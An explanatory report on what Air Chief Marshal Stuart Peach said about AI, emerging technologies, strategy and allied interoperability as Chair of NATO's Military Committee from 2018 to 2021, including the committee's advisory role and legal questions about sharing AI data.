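# Stuart Peach on AI and emerging technologies as Chair of the NATO Military Committee, 2018–2021

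## The office Peach held and what NATO means by emerging technologies

Air Chief Marshal Sir Stuart Peach, now Lord Peach, is a retired Royal Air Force officer who chaired NATO's Military Committee from 29 June 2018 to 25 June 2021. He had led the British armed forces as Chief of the Defence Staff since July 2016, and earlier ran British defence intelligence and then the headquarters for British joint operations. The member states' chiefs of defence, their most senior officers, elected him in September 2017 after a campaign that the Ministry of Defence described as lengthy in *UK Defence Chief appointed as NATO Chairman of Military Committee* (2017).

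During Peach's term, the member states agreed which new military technologies to prioritize, including AI. NATO's first AI strategy followed in October 2021, a few months after he left. He said fairly little about AI in public during this time and often spoke as the representative of a committee, so this report explains his office before discussing his statements.

NATO's own pages give different dates for the end of his term as Chair. In its notice of his departure, NATO (2021) announced that his three-year tenure ended that day, 25 June 2021. NATO's profile page, *Air Chief Marshal Sir Stuart Peach*, gives his term as 9 June 2018 to 9 October 2021. The notice is the better source because NATO issued it on the day he left, and the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, also gives June 2021 in its biography, *Air Chief Marshal Lord Peach KG GBE KCB DL*. The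 difference matters slightly because, by the profile's dates, he was still in office in early October 2021, the month when ministers adopted the AI strategy. Shortly before leaving, he changed the title of the post from "Chairman" to "Chair", so both words appear in documents about him.

### The route of military advice

The Military Committee consists of the chiefs of defence, who meet three times a year, twice at NATO headquarters in Brussels and once in a member country. Between meetings, each chief relies on a permanent Military Representative in Brussels, usually a three-star general or admiral. The representatives meet at least once a week. Iceland has no armed forces and sends a civilian. The committee works by consensus, so its advice needed the agreement of 29 members when Peach arrived and 30 after North Macedonia joined in March 2020.

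The chair records the guidance on which the chiefs agree and takes it to the Secretary General, NATO's civilian head, and to the North Atlantic Council, where the member governments make political decisions. When Peach took office, NATO (2018) described the chair as the "conduit" for the chiefs' advice. The Council is meant to receive this advice before it makes a political decision, including when ministers rather than ambassadors sit on it. According to NATO's *Military Committee*, the Council routinely seeks the advice before authorising any military activity or operation.

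A good deal of staff work lies behind each piece of advice. In a brochure from the year before Peach took over, NATO (2017) broke the process into six steps:

1. The Council asks the committee for advice that all the chiefs of defence can accept.
2. The International Military Staff, a body of about 500 people that serves the committee, turns the political request into military direction. It then asks one or both of NATO's strategic commands how they would carry out the task and what people and money they would need.
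3. The commands send their answer to the committee, usually with a first assessment by the staff.
4. The Military Representatives respond, each from a national standpoint.
5. Where they disagree, working groups of national officers and specialists try to sort out the problem.
6. The committee sends the agreed text to the Council, along with the original advice from the commands.

The sixth step lets the Council compare what the commanders first proposed with what the nations were willing to agree to, which outsiders can seldom do. The same process applied to operational plans, conceptual papers and policy proposals, so a paper on AI would have gone through much the same steps as a plan for a mission in Kosovo.

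### What the chair could and could not do

The chair is NATO's most senior military officer, though that common description is a little misleading because it suggests a commander. NATO says the chair's authority comes from the committee, and that the chair answers to the committee for how he or she uses it. NATO's *Chairman of the Military Committee*, a page from 2012, when the Danish general Knud Bartels held the post, used nearly identical wording. These limits therefore applied before Peach took the post and after he left it.

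The chair convenes and runs the committee's meetings, guides the agenda, and works through differing national positions until everyone can accept a text. He represents the committee at the Council and the Nuclear Planning Group. He issues directives to the strategic commanders and the head of the International Military Staff, though always on the committee's behalf. He is also the Alliance's senior military spokesperson, and most of the public record on Peach comes from his work in that role.

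The chair of the Military Committee cannot command forces, set policy or buy equipment. The committee sends recommendations to the North Atlantic Council, which decides policy. The member states supply most of NATO's forces and equip them through their own procurement systems, so a chair who wanted armies to adopt AI faster could only urge them to do so. On taking office, Peach described the job exactly when he promised that "I will provide military advice to the North Atlantic Council". In the same sentence he undertook to ensure that NATO kept adapting, which no chair could do alone.

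Two supreme commanders, rather than the Chair of the Military Committee, hold command in NATO. The Supreme Allied Commander Europe (SACEUR) plans and conducts all NATO operations from a headquarters near Mons in Belgium. By tradition SACEUR is an American who also commands United States forces in Europe. The Supreme Allied Commander Transformation (SACT) heads Allied Command Transformation (ACT) in Norfolk, Virginia, and works on what NATO's forces, capabilities and doctrine should become. For example, SACEUR would direct an urgent move of troops to Estonia, while SACT would study how drones should change a brigade over the next decade. Both report to the Military Committee, according to NATO's *Allied Command Operations (ACO)* for SACEUR and NATO for SACT.

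The transformation command is the more important of the two for AI. According to NATO, its commander, SACT, has direct access to the chiefs of defence and makes recommendations to NATO's political and military authorities. Ideas about technology could therefore reach the top of the Alliance without starting with the chair, so a NATO decision on AI during Peach's term is, on its own, weak evidence that he pressed for it.

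### Emerging and disruptive technologies

NATO uses the label "emerging and disruptive technologies" (EDTs) for new technologies that it expects to change how wars are fought. In *Science & Technology Trends 2020-2040*, a study for NATO's Science & Technology Organization, Reding and Eaton (2020) define the two adjectives separately. They call a technology emerging if they expect it to mature between 2020 and 2040 and it either is not yet widely used or has unclear effects on the Alliance. They call it disruptive if they expect it to have a major, perhaps revolutionary, effect on NATO's defence, security or internal business over the same period.

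In late 2019 NATO settled on seven areas:

- data
- artificial intelligence
- autonomy
- quantum technologies
- biotechnology and human enhancement
- hypersonic technologies, chiefly missiles that fly at more than five times the speed of sound
- space

Reding and Eaton expected data, AI, autonomy, space and hypersonics to disrupt military capabilities within five to ten years, if they were not doing so already. They expected quantum technologies and biotechnology to take ten to twenty years.

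The list had seven areas throughout Peach's term but has since changed. According to NATO's *Innovation and technology*, defence ministers added two areas in 2022: novel materials and manufacturing, and energy and propulsion. In 2023 they added next-generation communications networks and removed data, on the grounds that it had become part of NATO's work generally. These changes produced the nine areas listed in NATO Allied Command Transformation's *Digital Transformation*.

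*Emerging disruptive technologies*, a paper from the British think tank the Council on Geostrategy, criticises the word "disruptive" because every major breakthrough upsets what went before it. Its example is HMS Dreadnought, the first battleship with an all-big-gun armament. That criticism of the word seems fair, though Reding and Eaton did try to measure disruption. They counted an improvement of 10 to 50% in some defining quality, such as range or accuracy, as moderate, 50 to 100% as high, and anything beyond that, or the ability to do something previously impractical, as revolutionary. But they conceded that the scale was somewhat subjective and imprecise. "EDT" is probably best read as an administrative category. NATO undertakes to write a strategy, policy or plan for each area on the list, and an area's inclusion reflects NATO's priorities more than the physics or the software.

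### AI and autonomy

AI and autonomy are separate entries on the list, although speakers often treat them as one. Reding and Eaton define AI as the ability of machines to perform tasks that normally require human intelligence, such as recognising patterns, learning from experience or making predictions. They define autonomy as a system's ability to respond to uncertain situations by independently choosing among courses of action to achieve a goal. Systems can range from fully manual to fully autonomous.

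Project Maven, an American programme, is an example of AI. It uses target recognition to identify hostile fighters and equipment, according to *Helping NATO to Embrace Artificial Intelligence*, from the Center for European Policy Analysis. Such software can pick out a vehicle in an image and leave everything after that to a person. Reding and Eaton's example of autonomy is a helicopter that flies part of its route with no one at the controls, to bring ammunition to troops or carry out the wounded. It is autonomous because it acts without waiting for instructions, whatever software it runs on. They note that most autonomous systems up to 2020 followed fixed rules and remained under some direct human control.

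AI and autonomy overlap more and more in practice, because AI lets a machine handle situations that its designers did not write rules for. In its October 2022 plan for autonomy, NATO called data and AI "key enablers of autonomy". It applied its principles for the responsible use of AI to "AI-enabled autonomous systems", a phrase that allows for autonomous systems without AI. The plan also aimed for the Allies to develop a shared understanding of what autonomous systems are, so presumably they did not yet have one, more than a year after Peach left office. The problem is worse with weapons. Taddeo and Blanchard (2022) found in *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems* that official definitions, including NATO's, stress different aspects and so lead to different ways of handling the ethical and legal problems.

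A NATO officer who spoke of AI in 2019 was most likely thinking of software that sorts images or predicts when an engine will fail. Reding and Eaton rated applied AI as potentially revolutionary and expected it to mature around 2030, but they mostly had in mind sensor processing, intelligence analysis, logistics and advice to commanders. They thought human-level AI unlikely within twenty years. In July 2024, NATO revised its AI strategy to take account of generative AI.

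### Whose view is it?

It is hard to say what Peach himself thought, because as chair he would have had to present the nations' consensus even if he privately doubted it. He would also have helped shape that consensus, since reconciling the nations was his job, but the agreed text does not show which phrases came from him and which from national representatives. At a meeting of the chiefs of defence, according to the US Department of War, he called the security situation "the most unpredictable it has been for many years". The wording does not show whether this was his own judgment as a former intelligence chief or the agreed assessment of 29 nations.

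As chairman, Peach signed a foreword to Reding and Eaton's study, in which he wrote that NATO nations "must remain at the forefront of innovation". According to a disclaimer on the page before the foreword, the study does not represent the official position of NATO or of any government. Peach welcomed the study as a guide for the Alliance, but he did not mention AI in the foreword, and it would be a mistake to credit him with the study's AI forecasts.

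The rest of this report uses three labels. *His own view* means what Peach said or signed in his own name without presenting it as agreed by the chiefs. The clearest cases are in the first person, such as "my belief in the essential role of NATO" in his farewell. The foreword also counts, though less certainly, because staff often draft such texts. *The committee's view* means what he reported as the chiefs' agreed position or said on their behalf, typically at the opening or close of one of their meetings. *NATO policy* means what the Council, ministers or heads of government adopted, such as the AI strategy.

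In its notice of Peach's departure, NATO wrote that he had "overseen" the adoption of the first NATO Military Strategy in over fifty years. Overseeing a committee while it agrees a text is an achievement, but it does not make the chair the author. Where a statement could be either his own view or the committee's, it is safer to attribute it to the committee, because the chiefs had elected him to speak for it.

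## What Peach said about AI and new technology

Peach gave his only substantial public answer on AI as chair in November 2019, when a reporter in Washington asked him about it. His other remarks on technology are mostly a sentence or two in speeches about Russia, Afghanistan and the readiness of forces. They usually refer to "disruptive technologies" or "innovation" without naming a specific technology.

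### Early remarks, 2018 and 2019

There is little sign that Peach arrived at NATO as an advocate of AI. In *Valedictory Address as Chief of the Defence Staff*, given in June 2018, about three weeks before he became chair, Peach (2018) singled out cyber capabilities, space and ballistic missile defence as future needs for British forces. He did not mention AI in his prepared remarks, and he talked more about people than machines. He wanted engineers to be able to move between the forces, industry and teaching without harming their careers, and he was "quite relaxed" about a cyber force that never deployed overseas. These were his own views, though he gave them as Britain's defence chief.

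Peach made his first statement on new technology as chair on 16 January 2019, when he briefed the press after a meeting of the chiefs of defence. He said that the chiefs had discussed how disruptive technologies would influence the planning and execution of future operations, and that NATO needed "a key role in developing those technologies to maintain an advantage". This is best treated as the committee's view, although Peach said only that the chiefs "discussed" technology, whereas they "agreed" that Russia and international terror groups were major challenges (full statement in NATO, 2019).

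A key role in development was an ambitious goal for NATO, whose members buy most of their own equipment. The role may have involved testing technology more than building it. At the same meeting, ACT, the transformation command, briefed the chiefs on using experiments, trials and simulation to turn strategic thinking into capabilities.

Peach spoke about new technology again on 22 May 2019, the day the chiefs agreed the NATO Military Strategy. In opening remarks published by NATO, he said that the Alliance was "increasing our efforts on disruptive technologies". In *Press Statement*, Peach (2019) later reported that the chiefs had stressed the need to "remain at the forefront of innovation". Both statements represent the committee's view, and neither mentions a specific technology or project.

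Technology barely came up on other occasions that year. In March, Defense News interviewed him at ACT's headquarters, a natural place to discuss AI, but asked about Russia, Turkey, defence spending and the movement of troops across Europe. In July he gave a keynote in London on multi-domain operations, which combine action on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in cyberspace. NATO's summary of the speech mentions cyber and space but not AI, though he may have said more than it records.

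### The Defense Writers Group, November 2019

Peach gave his fullest known answer on AI on 13 November 2019 to the Defense Writers Group, a forum in Washington where defence journalists question officials. He was in the city for the NATO Industry Forum, a conference with defence companies that opened that afternoon. Most of the questions in the transcript (Defense Writers Group, 2019) are about Ukraine, Russia, Turkey and the readiness of NATO's forces. The last question came from a Defense Daily reporter, who asked how NATO was thinking about using AI to assist its decision-making and strengthen coordination among its members, and about "ethical implications that have to be worked through".

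Peach began by saying that NATO's command in Norfolk, Virginia, was already running workshops on innovation and on how NATO would "embrace artificial intelligence". He also mentioned an away day held on the subject in Belgium, which was most likely the meeting at Genval, outside Brussels.

He then said it was important for NATO to work not only with large companies but also with small and medium-sized firms, and with academic and educational institutions, that had "got a good idea". The message suited the occasion, as he was about to spend 24 hours with company executives. Chairs of the Military Committee also tend to say this. In September 2025, according to NATO, a later chair, Admiral Cavo Dragone, praised the "creativity, agility, and niche expertise" of small firms in AI and other fields.

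He named uses for AI only when the reporter pressed him for details of the work in Norfolk. He said NATO had been aware of big data and AI for years and now had to turn that awareness into practical projects. These would help "with command and control, with resilience, with logistics support and so on". Command and control is how commanders follow events, make decisions and pass on orders, and logistics is moving and supplying forces. Resilience is a vaguer term, but earlier in the session he had used it for keeping networks and supplies going under strain. He did not mention weapons, describe any system or say what the software would do.

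Peach was optimistic about the timing. He said twice that NATO was "right on the edge," once of exciting innovation and once of making the use of AI "for peaceful purposes in support of a defensive alliance" a reality. He added, "We're quite close."

The optimism counts as Peach's own view because he said "I think" each time, was answering a question rather than reading a text, and did not claim that the chiefs agreed with him. His remarks about the workshops only report NATO's activities.

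Peach said very little about ethics in his two replies, which total a little over 300 words. The phrases "for the right purposes" and "for peaceful purposes in support of a defensive alliance" are the only ones that arguably bear on it. He did not say what the wrong purposes would be or who would decide.

"Peaceful purposes" seems to describe the Alliance more than the software. Peach had called NATO a defensive alliance several times that morning, and in September 2020 he said space could serve "peaceful purposes" but also aggressive ones. A command and control system helps officers direct force, including lethal force, so "peaceful" cannot rule out much. He probably meant that NATO would use AI to deter attacks and defend its members, not to start wars. This concerns when NATO would fight and leaves open what AI systems could do once it was fighting.

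Peach had discussed the law of war earlier in the session, when a CNN reporter asked how the nature of war had changed. He described "a steady erosion of the rules of war" and contrasted terrorist groups' disregard for the law of armed conflict with NATO's commitment to it. He worried that digital media made the truth about a battlefield harder to establish, and recalled from his time as British defence chief how vital it was that families of casualties heard the news from the military chain of command. He spoke with more feeling here than he did about AI, but he did not connect the two subjects. In fairness, ethics was the last of several parts of the AI question, and the session ran out of time straight after the follow-up.

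### Which command in Norfolk?

NATO had two headquarters in Norfolk, and Peach did not say in his answer which one he meant. Defense Daily took it to be Joint Force Command Norfolk, a new operational headquarters, and described it as the central hub for exploring uses of AI. This was almost certainly a mistake, because the workshops belonged to the other headquarters, Allied Command Transformation (ACT).

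Peach said that a general led the command in question, though the transcriber could not make out the name. Defense Daily noted in the same article that a vice admiral, Andrew Lewis, led the joint force command. In his answer just before the AI question, Peach had also said that making the right choices for future investment was "precisely why we have Allied Command Transformation just south of here", but he had described the joint force command as a small headquarters that would focus mainly on reinforcement across the Atlantic. Two months later, in remarks that NATO (2020) published, he credited the leadership of General André Lanata, the head of ACT, with innovation that included "the use of emerging and disruptive technologies".

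The article also says the session was on a Tuesday, although 13 November 2019 was a Wednesday, and calls the away day an "executive meeting". Naming the wrong headquarters is the more serious error because it makes AI look closer to front-line use than it was. Workshops at an operational headquarters, unlike those at ACT, would suggest that commanders were preparing to use AI themselves.

### Was practical use "quite close"?

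Peach gave no date for his forecast and no way to tell whether it had come true. Experiments were already under way or planned when he spoke. Defense One's *How NATO's Transformation Chief Is Pushing the Alliance to Keep Up* (2018) described ACT's plans to test whether AI could help detect and identify people attacking a logistics base, along with other work on robotics and human-machine teams. Peach presumably meant more than experiments, since he wanted to get from ideas to "practicality".

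A month after the forecast, on 12 December 2019, Peach and the Military Representatives visited the NATO Communications and Information Agency in The Hague, which supplies NATO's communications and information systems. Its general manager, Kevin Scheid, said the agency helped NATO "explore emerging technologies like artificial intelligence", according to NATO's report of the visit (NATO, 2019). Peach himself spoke about NATO's new surveillance drones, which would provide information to "inform crucial decisions". AI is an obvious tool for sorting such information, but NATO's report does not quote him saying so.

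There is no clear public evidence that NATO as an organisation was using AI in its operations by July 2021, a few weeks after Peach left. It was still "finalizing its first landmark strategy on AI" (NATO, 2021). NATO may still have been using AI, because armed forces often use a technology before they have a policy for it, and some of NATO's work is secret. Some members also had their own AI systems, such as the American Project Maven. If Peach meant working systems, his forecast looks too optimistic. Reding and Eaton were more cautious and expected applied AI to mature around 2030.

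### Innovation and deterrence, 2020 and 2021

After November 2019 Peach went back to speaking in general terms. He praised Lanata's work on emerging technologies when he opened the chiefs' meeting of January 2020, but Peach (2020) left technology out of his summary of the results. In September 2020, Peach (2020, *Opening remarks*) told the chiefs of wider challenges "for economic and technological supremacy" but did not mention AI. Ten days later, a senior NATO official showed more passion for the subject than Peach had, giving a whole speech on it to a conference in Berlin. According to NATO, the official said that AI would change "the way we defend ourselves" and joked that the audience might be surprised to hear someone from NATO speak so passionately about it.

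His most developed point about technology in these years came on 27 January 2021. Peach (2021), in *Opening Remarks*, called innovation "an essential part of deterrence and defence" and said that investment had to accompany it if NATO was to keep its technological edge. He did not spell out the reasoning, but in May 2019 he had said that deterrence meant convincing a potential aggressor that the consequences of coercion or conflict would outweigh the gains. By that reasoning, research spending helps to prevent a war as well as to win one, because if NATO's equipment falls behind, the consequences of attacking look less severe and forces that used to deter an attack may no longer do so.

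Peach supported the point by claiming that NATO's ability to innovate had "guaranteed our military superiority over seven decades". The size of members' forces and American nuclear weapons surely also contributed. He also mentioned the more than 6,000 scientists and engineers in NATO's research organisation, and its links with universities. This somewhat resembles his interest in engineers in 2018 and in universities in 2019, and may be the closest his remarks on technology come to a personal theme.

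The January speech counts as the committee's view, though that label is slightly awkward. Peach spoke to the chiefs before they had debated anything that day, and in his closing statement, published by NATO, he did not report any conclusion they had reached about innovation. He did pass on the Secretary General's call to "invest in modern capabilities".

On 18 May 2021, in his last opening speech to the chiefs, Peach (2021, *Opening remarks*) listed disruptive technologies among the threats NATO faced, together with cyber-attacks, nuclear proliferation and climate change. A few sentences later he said, "We are investing in emerging and disruptive technologies in NATO." The two statements are consistent if he meant that rivals could use against NATO the same kinds of technology that NATO wanted for itself, but he did not explain. The list was probably standard wording, since the Secretary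 General, Jens Stoltenberg, gave a very similar one in June, in a speech published by NATO (2021), that included terrorism, cyber attacks, disruptive technologies and climate change. The May remarks are therefore better evidence of NATO's common language than of Peach's own views.

### China and facial recognition

The Financial Times published an interview with Peach on 25 June 2021, the day he left office. In the text reproduced in *Senior NATO Officer Says China's Rapid Military Evolution 'Shocking'* (2021), he called it "quite shocking how quickly China has built ships". He was also struck by China's modernisation of its air force and its investment in "cyber and other forms of information management, not least facial recognition".

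Facial recognition, software that matches images of faces to identities, is a common use of AI, so the remark is the closest Peach came to discussing a rival's AI in particular. However, he treated facial recognition as part of information management, and did not use the term AI or say what the Chinese armed forces did with the software. He then turned to ships and troops, saying that a Chinese leader with a large, modern force would naturally deploy it and move it around. He also wondered aloud what the large defence sections in China's embassies were for.

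Peach gave this as his own view, speaking in the first person as an officer with nearly 50 years of service. Twelve days earlier, however, AFP's *NATO members need stronger China policy* (2021) had reported Stoltenberg's comments on the subject, which covered China's navy, its heavy spending on new military equipment and its use of modern technology for monitoring. Stoltenberg presented the monitoring as evidence that China did not share NATO's values. Peach listed facial recognition among military investments, and in the published quotations he did not mention the rights of the people under surveillance.

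### Autonomous weapons and human control

As chair, Peach seems to have said nothing in public about autonomous weapons or how much control people should keep over military AI. He raised neither subject in his opening remarks to the chiefs in January and September 2020 and January and May 2021, or in his closing statements in January 2020 and January 2021. He did not mention AI by name in any of them.

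Others at NATO did discuss these questions. In May 2018 General Denis Mercier, then the head of ACT, told Defense One that one of its experiments did not need a "man in the loop", a person who has to approve the machine's action, because that would slow the process down. In March 2021 the Deputy Secretary General, Mircea Geoană, wanted NATO to lead a "values-based approach to defence innovation", according to NATO (2021). In January 2026 GovCon Exec (2026) reported that NATO's science organisation had released a study of how to keep meaningful human control over military AI.

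Journalists rarely asked Peach about AI, and his speeches to the chiefs followed the agenda of the day, so his silence on the subject does not show indifference. The Council was also responsible for setting rules on the use of AI, and he may have preferred to leave the public argument to NATO's political leaders.

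## Military adaptation and interoperability

Peach spoke much more about strategy and about whether allied forces could work together than about AI. Much of what he said about technology comes from his accounts of three documents that NATO's military authorities produced during his term: a military strategy and two concepts for implementing it.

### One strategy and two concepts

Peach explained most clearly how the documents fit together when he opened the chiefs' meeting on 27 January 2021. He described the NATO Military Strategy as a guide to what NATO's forces should put first and how they should deal with threats, both now and later. One of the two concepts, for the Deterrence and Defence of the Euro-Atlantic Area, builds on the strategy and covers roughly how to use NATO's existing forces to respond to threats it has already identified. The NATO Warfighting Capstone Concept looks 20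 years ahead and broadly covers which forces to develop.

The strategy began in 2017, when the chiefs of defence told NATO's military authorities to review the existing one. Peach was one of those chiefs, as head of the British armed forces, so he probably had some part in commissioning the text as well as overseeing its completion. The chiefs agreed it by consensus on 22 May 2019, and Peach called it a "handrail" that day. Years later, in a speech published by the Royal Australian Air Force (2024), he again used the image, saying that strategies are a handrail for a future nobody can predict. The Washington Times (2019) reported that General Joseph Dunford, then the most senior American officer, told an audience in Washington that the strategy provided the framework for NATO's plans if deterrence failed.

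In September 2019 Peach told the chiefs that this was the first new military strategy since 1967 (NATO, 2019). A NATO reference list gives the strategy's number as MC 0400/4 and its title as "Comprehensive Defence and Shared Response". The final digit suggests that there were earlier documents in the series, and Peach himself had said that the chiefs wanted an "existing strategy" reviewed. He probably meant that NATO had not agreed a full military strategy since 1967, although it had written other guidance.

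New technology seems to enter the strategy mainly as part of the threat. Shortly before he left office, Peach (2021) wrote in *NATO Electronic Warfare and Cyberspace Resilience* that NATO's thinking had shifted from capability-based to threat-based assessments, meaning that planners start with what an opponent might do and then ask what NATO needs, instead of starting with the forces available.

SACEUR's headquarters in Belgium developed the deterrence and defence concept under General Mike Scaparrotti and then General Tod Wolters. Stephen Covington, a longtime adviser there, was one of its main architects. He writes in *NATO's Concept for Deterrence and Defence of the Euro-Atlantic Area (DDA)* that the chiefs and defence ministers approved the concept in June 2020. It deals with two threats, Russia and terrorist groups. It informs defence plans for the whole NATO area, individual regions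 and domains such as cyber and space, and shapes the forces, alert system and exercises that support them. Peach said it also connects the strategy to the NATO defence planning process, through which the Alliance coordinates what its members develop.

As Peach described it, this concept leaves the least room for new technology, because it relies on "existing capabilities, people and technology". A plan could presumably include an AI tool already in service with an ally's forces, but not one that was still the subject of a workshop in Norfolk.

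AI would most likely enter NATO's long-term planning through the capstone concept. Ellison, who worked at ACT's headquarters as a contractor, writes in *Mastering the Fundamentals* (2021) that ACT developed the concept from 2019 with help from the member states, operational commanders and outside experts. Peach reminded the chiefs in September 2020 that they had directed the work. A year earlier he had told them that the concept would let NATO set priorities among capabilities, force development and experiments. Giving his own view in an interview at a conference in Canada in November 2018, he called himself "very committed" to experimentation and said it was "okay to fail when you experiment", according to Defense & Aerospace Report's *NATO's Peach on Simplifying Complex Defense Ideas for Public Debate, Trident Juncture* (2018).

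The concept organises the development of NATO's forces around five aims, which ACT calls imperatives:

- cognitive superiority, or understanding opponents and NATO itself better
- layered resilience, the ability of armed forces and civilian services to absorb shocks
- influence and power projection
- cross-domain command, which means preparing commanders to act in several domains at once
- integrated multi-domain defence

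AI could plausibly help with all five, most obviously with understanding opponents and with command. But the right mix of advanced systems, older equipment and cheap, expendable technologies such as drone swarms was still an open question in an article NATO's magazine published just after Peach left (NATO, 2021).

In January 2021 Peach said that the chiefs would "review and approve" the capstone concept. Allied Command Transformation's *Pandemic, NATO Warfighting Capstone Concept among Chiefs of Defence Priorities* (2021) reported that they had finalised their advice on it, which is more exact because the Council also had to agree. Defence ministers then endorsed the concept, and heads of state and government affirmed it at the Brussels summit in June 2021, the month Peach's term ended.

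### How much do the documents say about AI?

NATO has not released the three texts, so outsiders cannot check how much material on AI they contain. After the January 2021 meeting, Peach (2021) said that the details of the two concepts "remain classified".

ACT later published a short public version of the capstone concept. In it, NATO (2023) calls for "fully data-enabled" development and use of forces, better use of emerging and disruptive technologies, and defences against other countries' use of them. The document does not mention AI by name, but this omission is weak evidence about the classified text because the public version is a glossy summary that NATO updated after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

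Peach came closest to connecting AI with these documents in his May 2021 article. He wrote that the capstone concept would identify gaps in NATO's capabilities and recommend how to exploit emerging and disruptive technologies. He also said that NATO must consider new technologies for defence "in the age of artificial intelligence", and that the two concepts steer the resource plans needed "to make this a reality". He evidently expected the concepts to influence spending on technology, including AI, but did not specify projects or amounts.

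### The case for interoperability

Interoperability is the ability of different nations' forces, equipment and procedures to work together, and Peach raised it throughout his term. In Canada in 2018 he called it, along with standardisation and training, one of the Alliance's great strengths. In January 2021 he told the chiefs that forces under NATO command must be able to work together "despite differences in doctrine, language, structures". He said this ability comes from operations, exercises and training.

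Peach's basic argument was that no member could deal with the threats alone. In the May 2021 article he added that better interoperability saves nations money when they pool and share resources. That March, he told an association of electronic warfare specialists that an interoperable NATO was "greater than the sum of its parts" (quoted in Scott, 2021, *NATO Confronts the Challenge of a Congested and Contested Spectrum*). These arguments are hard to dispute and were common ground at NATO. Ellison likewise called interoperability an everyday priority, whereas forces had normally expected to need it on "day zero" of a conflict.

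According to a summary by Knight (2021), Peach spoke to John Kedar in a May 2021 interview about how NATO was adapting to "the plethora of sensors and AI" and about the difficulty of interoperability across 30 nations. Knight does not quote Peach on either subject.

### Turkey's S-400

Turkey's purchase of the S-400, a Russian air defence system, tested how far NATO could insist on interoperability. In October 2017 Peach's predecessor as chairman, General Petr Pavel, warned of "necessary consequences", according to Defense News' *NATO official* (2017). Pavel accepted that each nation makes its own defence decisions, but said the purchase would keep Turkey out of any integrated air defence system with its allies and might bring other technical restrictions.

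Peach was more guarded when asked about the S-400 in March 2019. He said acquisition was a national matter, and when the interviewer pressed him, he replied, "It's not NATO's business." The exchange is in Defense News' *NATO's top military official talks Russia, Turkey and the INF Treaty* (2019).

He gave a fuller answer in November 2019 at the Defense Writers Group, where a reporter asked whether the purchase had affected military relations with Turkey. Peach called procurement "a sovereign choice" but said NATO had always focused on interoperability and that "equipment has to be interoperable". The reporter pointed out that the S-400 was not. Peach replied that the issue was still under discussion, though not within NATO, and added, "It is not for the Alliance to tell nations what to buy."

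The two halves of Peach's answer are consistent only if "has to be" describes what equipment needs to work with other allies' equipment, rather than a rule about what members may buy. Stoltenberg had made the same distinction in July 2019. Bianet's *NATO* reported him as saying that each nation decides what to acquire but that the S-400 would not be integrated into NATO's air defences, a consequence Peach left out. NATO could therefore refuse to connect the system, but the heavier penalty came from a member state, the United States, which suspended Turkey from the F-35 fighter programme.

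The same limit would apply to AI. If an ally bought an AI system that the others did not trust, NATO could refuse to connect it or use its results, but could not stop the purchase. Refusing would also deprive the other allies of any information the system could have provided.

### The networks AI would need

The uses of AI that Peach named in 2019, such as command and logistics, need data from many countries, carried over networks the allies trust. At the same session in November 2019, a reporter asked how NATO would enforce its requirements for reliable telecommunications and whether it would restrict Chinese-made equipment in 5G, the fifth generation of mobile networks. Peach said that NATO had not reached a conclusion and that "there are different views". As chairman, he thought NATO should protect the networks it owns.

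The reporter then asked how far those networks depended on civilian infrastructure. Peach conceded that they "ultimately rely" on it and said that NATO had to make sure they were secure and resilient enough. This is the same problem as with the S-400, but less visible. NATO can secure its own equipment, but its traffic may still cross a national network whose supplier was chosen by a government or company.

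NATO defence ministers agreed in April 2020 to update the Alliance's baseline requirements for national resilience. In September, Peach told the chiefs that the update covered telecommunications (including 5G), supply chain security and foreign ownership of infrastructure. National governments still had to implement the requirements.

The committee's visit to NATO's communications agency in December 2019 also concerned the shared systems. Peach said there that the committee would play its part in "understanding and agreeing future requirements", according to NCI Agency (2019). He also cited an investment of 1.4 billion euros in new technologies, ranging from cyber security to surveillance and reconnaissance, and repeated the figure in his May 2021 article. He did not say whether any of the money was for AI.

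The Alliance Ground Surveillance drones he praised on the visit avoid part of the procurement problem. They are, in Peach's words, "collectively owned and operated by all NATO Allies", so each Ally does not have to buy its own drone and make it compatible with the others. The first aircraft had arrived the month before the visit, and SACEUR declared the fleet initially ready for missions in early 2021, according to Peach's article from that year. But NATO owns few systems collectively, and most of the data for a shared AI tool would probably still come from national equipment.

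Electronic warfare is the contest over the electromagnetic spectrum, which carries radio, radar and satellite navigation signals, and it includes jamming an opponent's signals. In an article on the subject, Peach wrote that opponents favoured cyber and electronic attacks because they were fairly cheap, and that such attacks were already in use. He wanted NATO to improve interoperability in both fields, and wrote that it was the body that could bring nations together on this and that "we should act like it".

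He had explained the difficulty more fully in his March talk, saying that the spectrum obeys the laws of physics, "so we can't just procure more", and that growing civilian use makes it harder for forces to train. Scott adds that 5G raises background noise, which reduces the detection range of military sensors. Peach's remedy was tougher exercises in which troops experienced the loss of radar, GPS and communications. He did not apply the point to AI, but an AI tool that relies on data from distant sensors would also work less well if an enemy jammed the link.

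Sdrakas (2026) argues in *Why NATO Needs a Federated EW Cloud Architecture* that NATO already has substantial electronic warfare data but cannot combine, release and use it fast enough. Releasing data depends partly on law and trust, which Peach's list of doctrine, language and structures did not include.

### What AI adds to the problem

Steven Hill, NATO's legal adviser until February 2020, set out these legal difficulties that year in an essay, *AI's Impact on Multilateral Military Cooperation*. He was giving his personal views, and NATO had no agreed policy on AI at the time. His main worry was that allies might use the same words to mean different things. France had adopted principles that included respect for international law and sufficient human control. The US Department of Defense wanted AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Hill thought it unclear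 whether states would agree on how to apply such principles to a specific military use.

Data were a second source of disagreement. AI systems need large amounts of data, and Hill found no agreed transatlantic approach to who owns them, who may share them and how others may use them. A country that collects military data with its own drones or intelligence service may not want an ally to train software on those data.

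The two problems could combine. Suppose that allies A and B are guarding the same stretch of coast, and A's software examines drone images and marks a truck as a probable missile launcher. Under A's rules, an officer may order a strike after checking the software's result. B's rules require an analyst to examine the original images and to know how the software was tested, but A's secrecy laws forbid it to share either. B receives the alert within seconds and in the right format but cannot act on it, even though both countries say they keep humans in control and their equipment is fully interoperable in the technical sense.

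NATO traditionally handles such differences through what Hill calls "legal interoperability". The Alliance expects each member to act lawfully within its own legal framework and does not require them all to follow a single body of law. In the example, the commander could give such targets to A and other work to B. That may be good enough when the differences are known in advance, but it works less well if a commander learns only during an operation that B cannot use A's results. This is presumably one reason Hill wanted the allies to start talking early.

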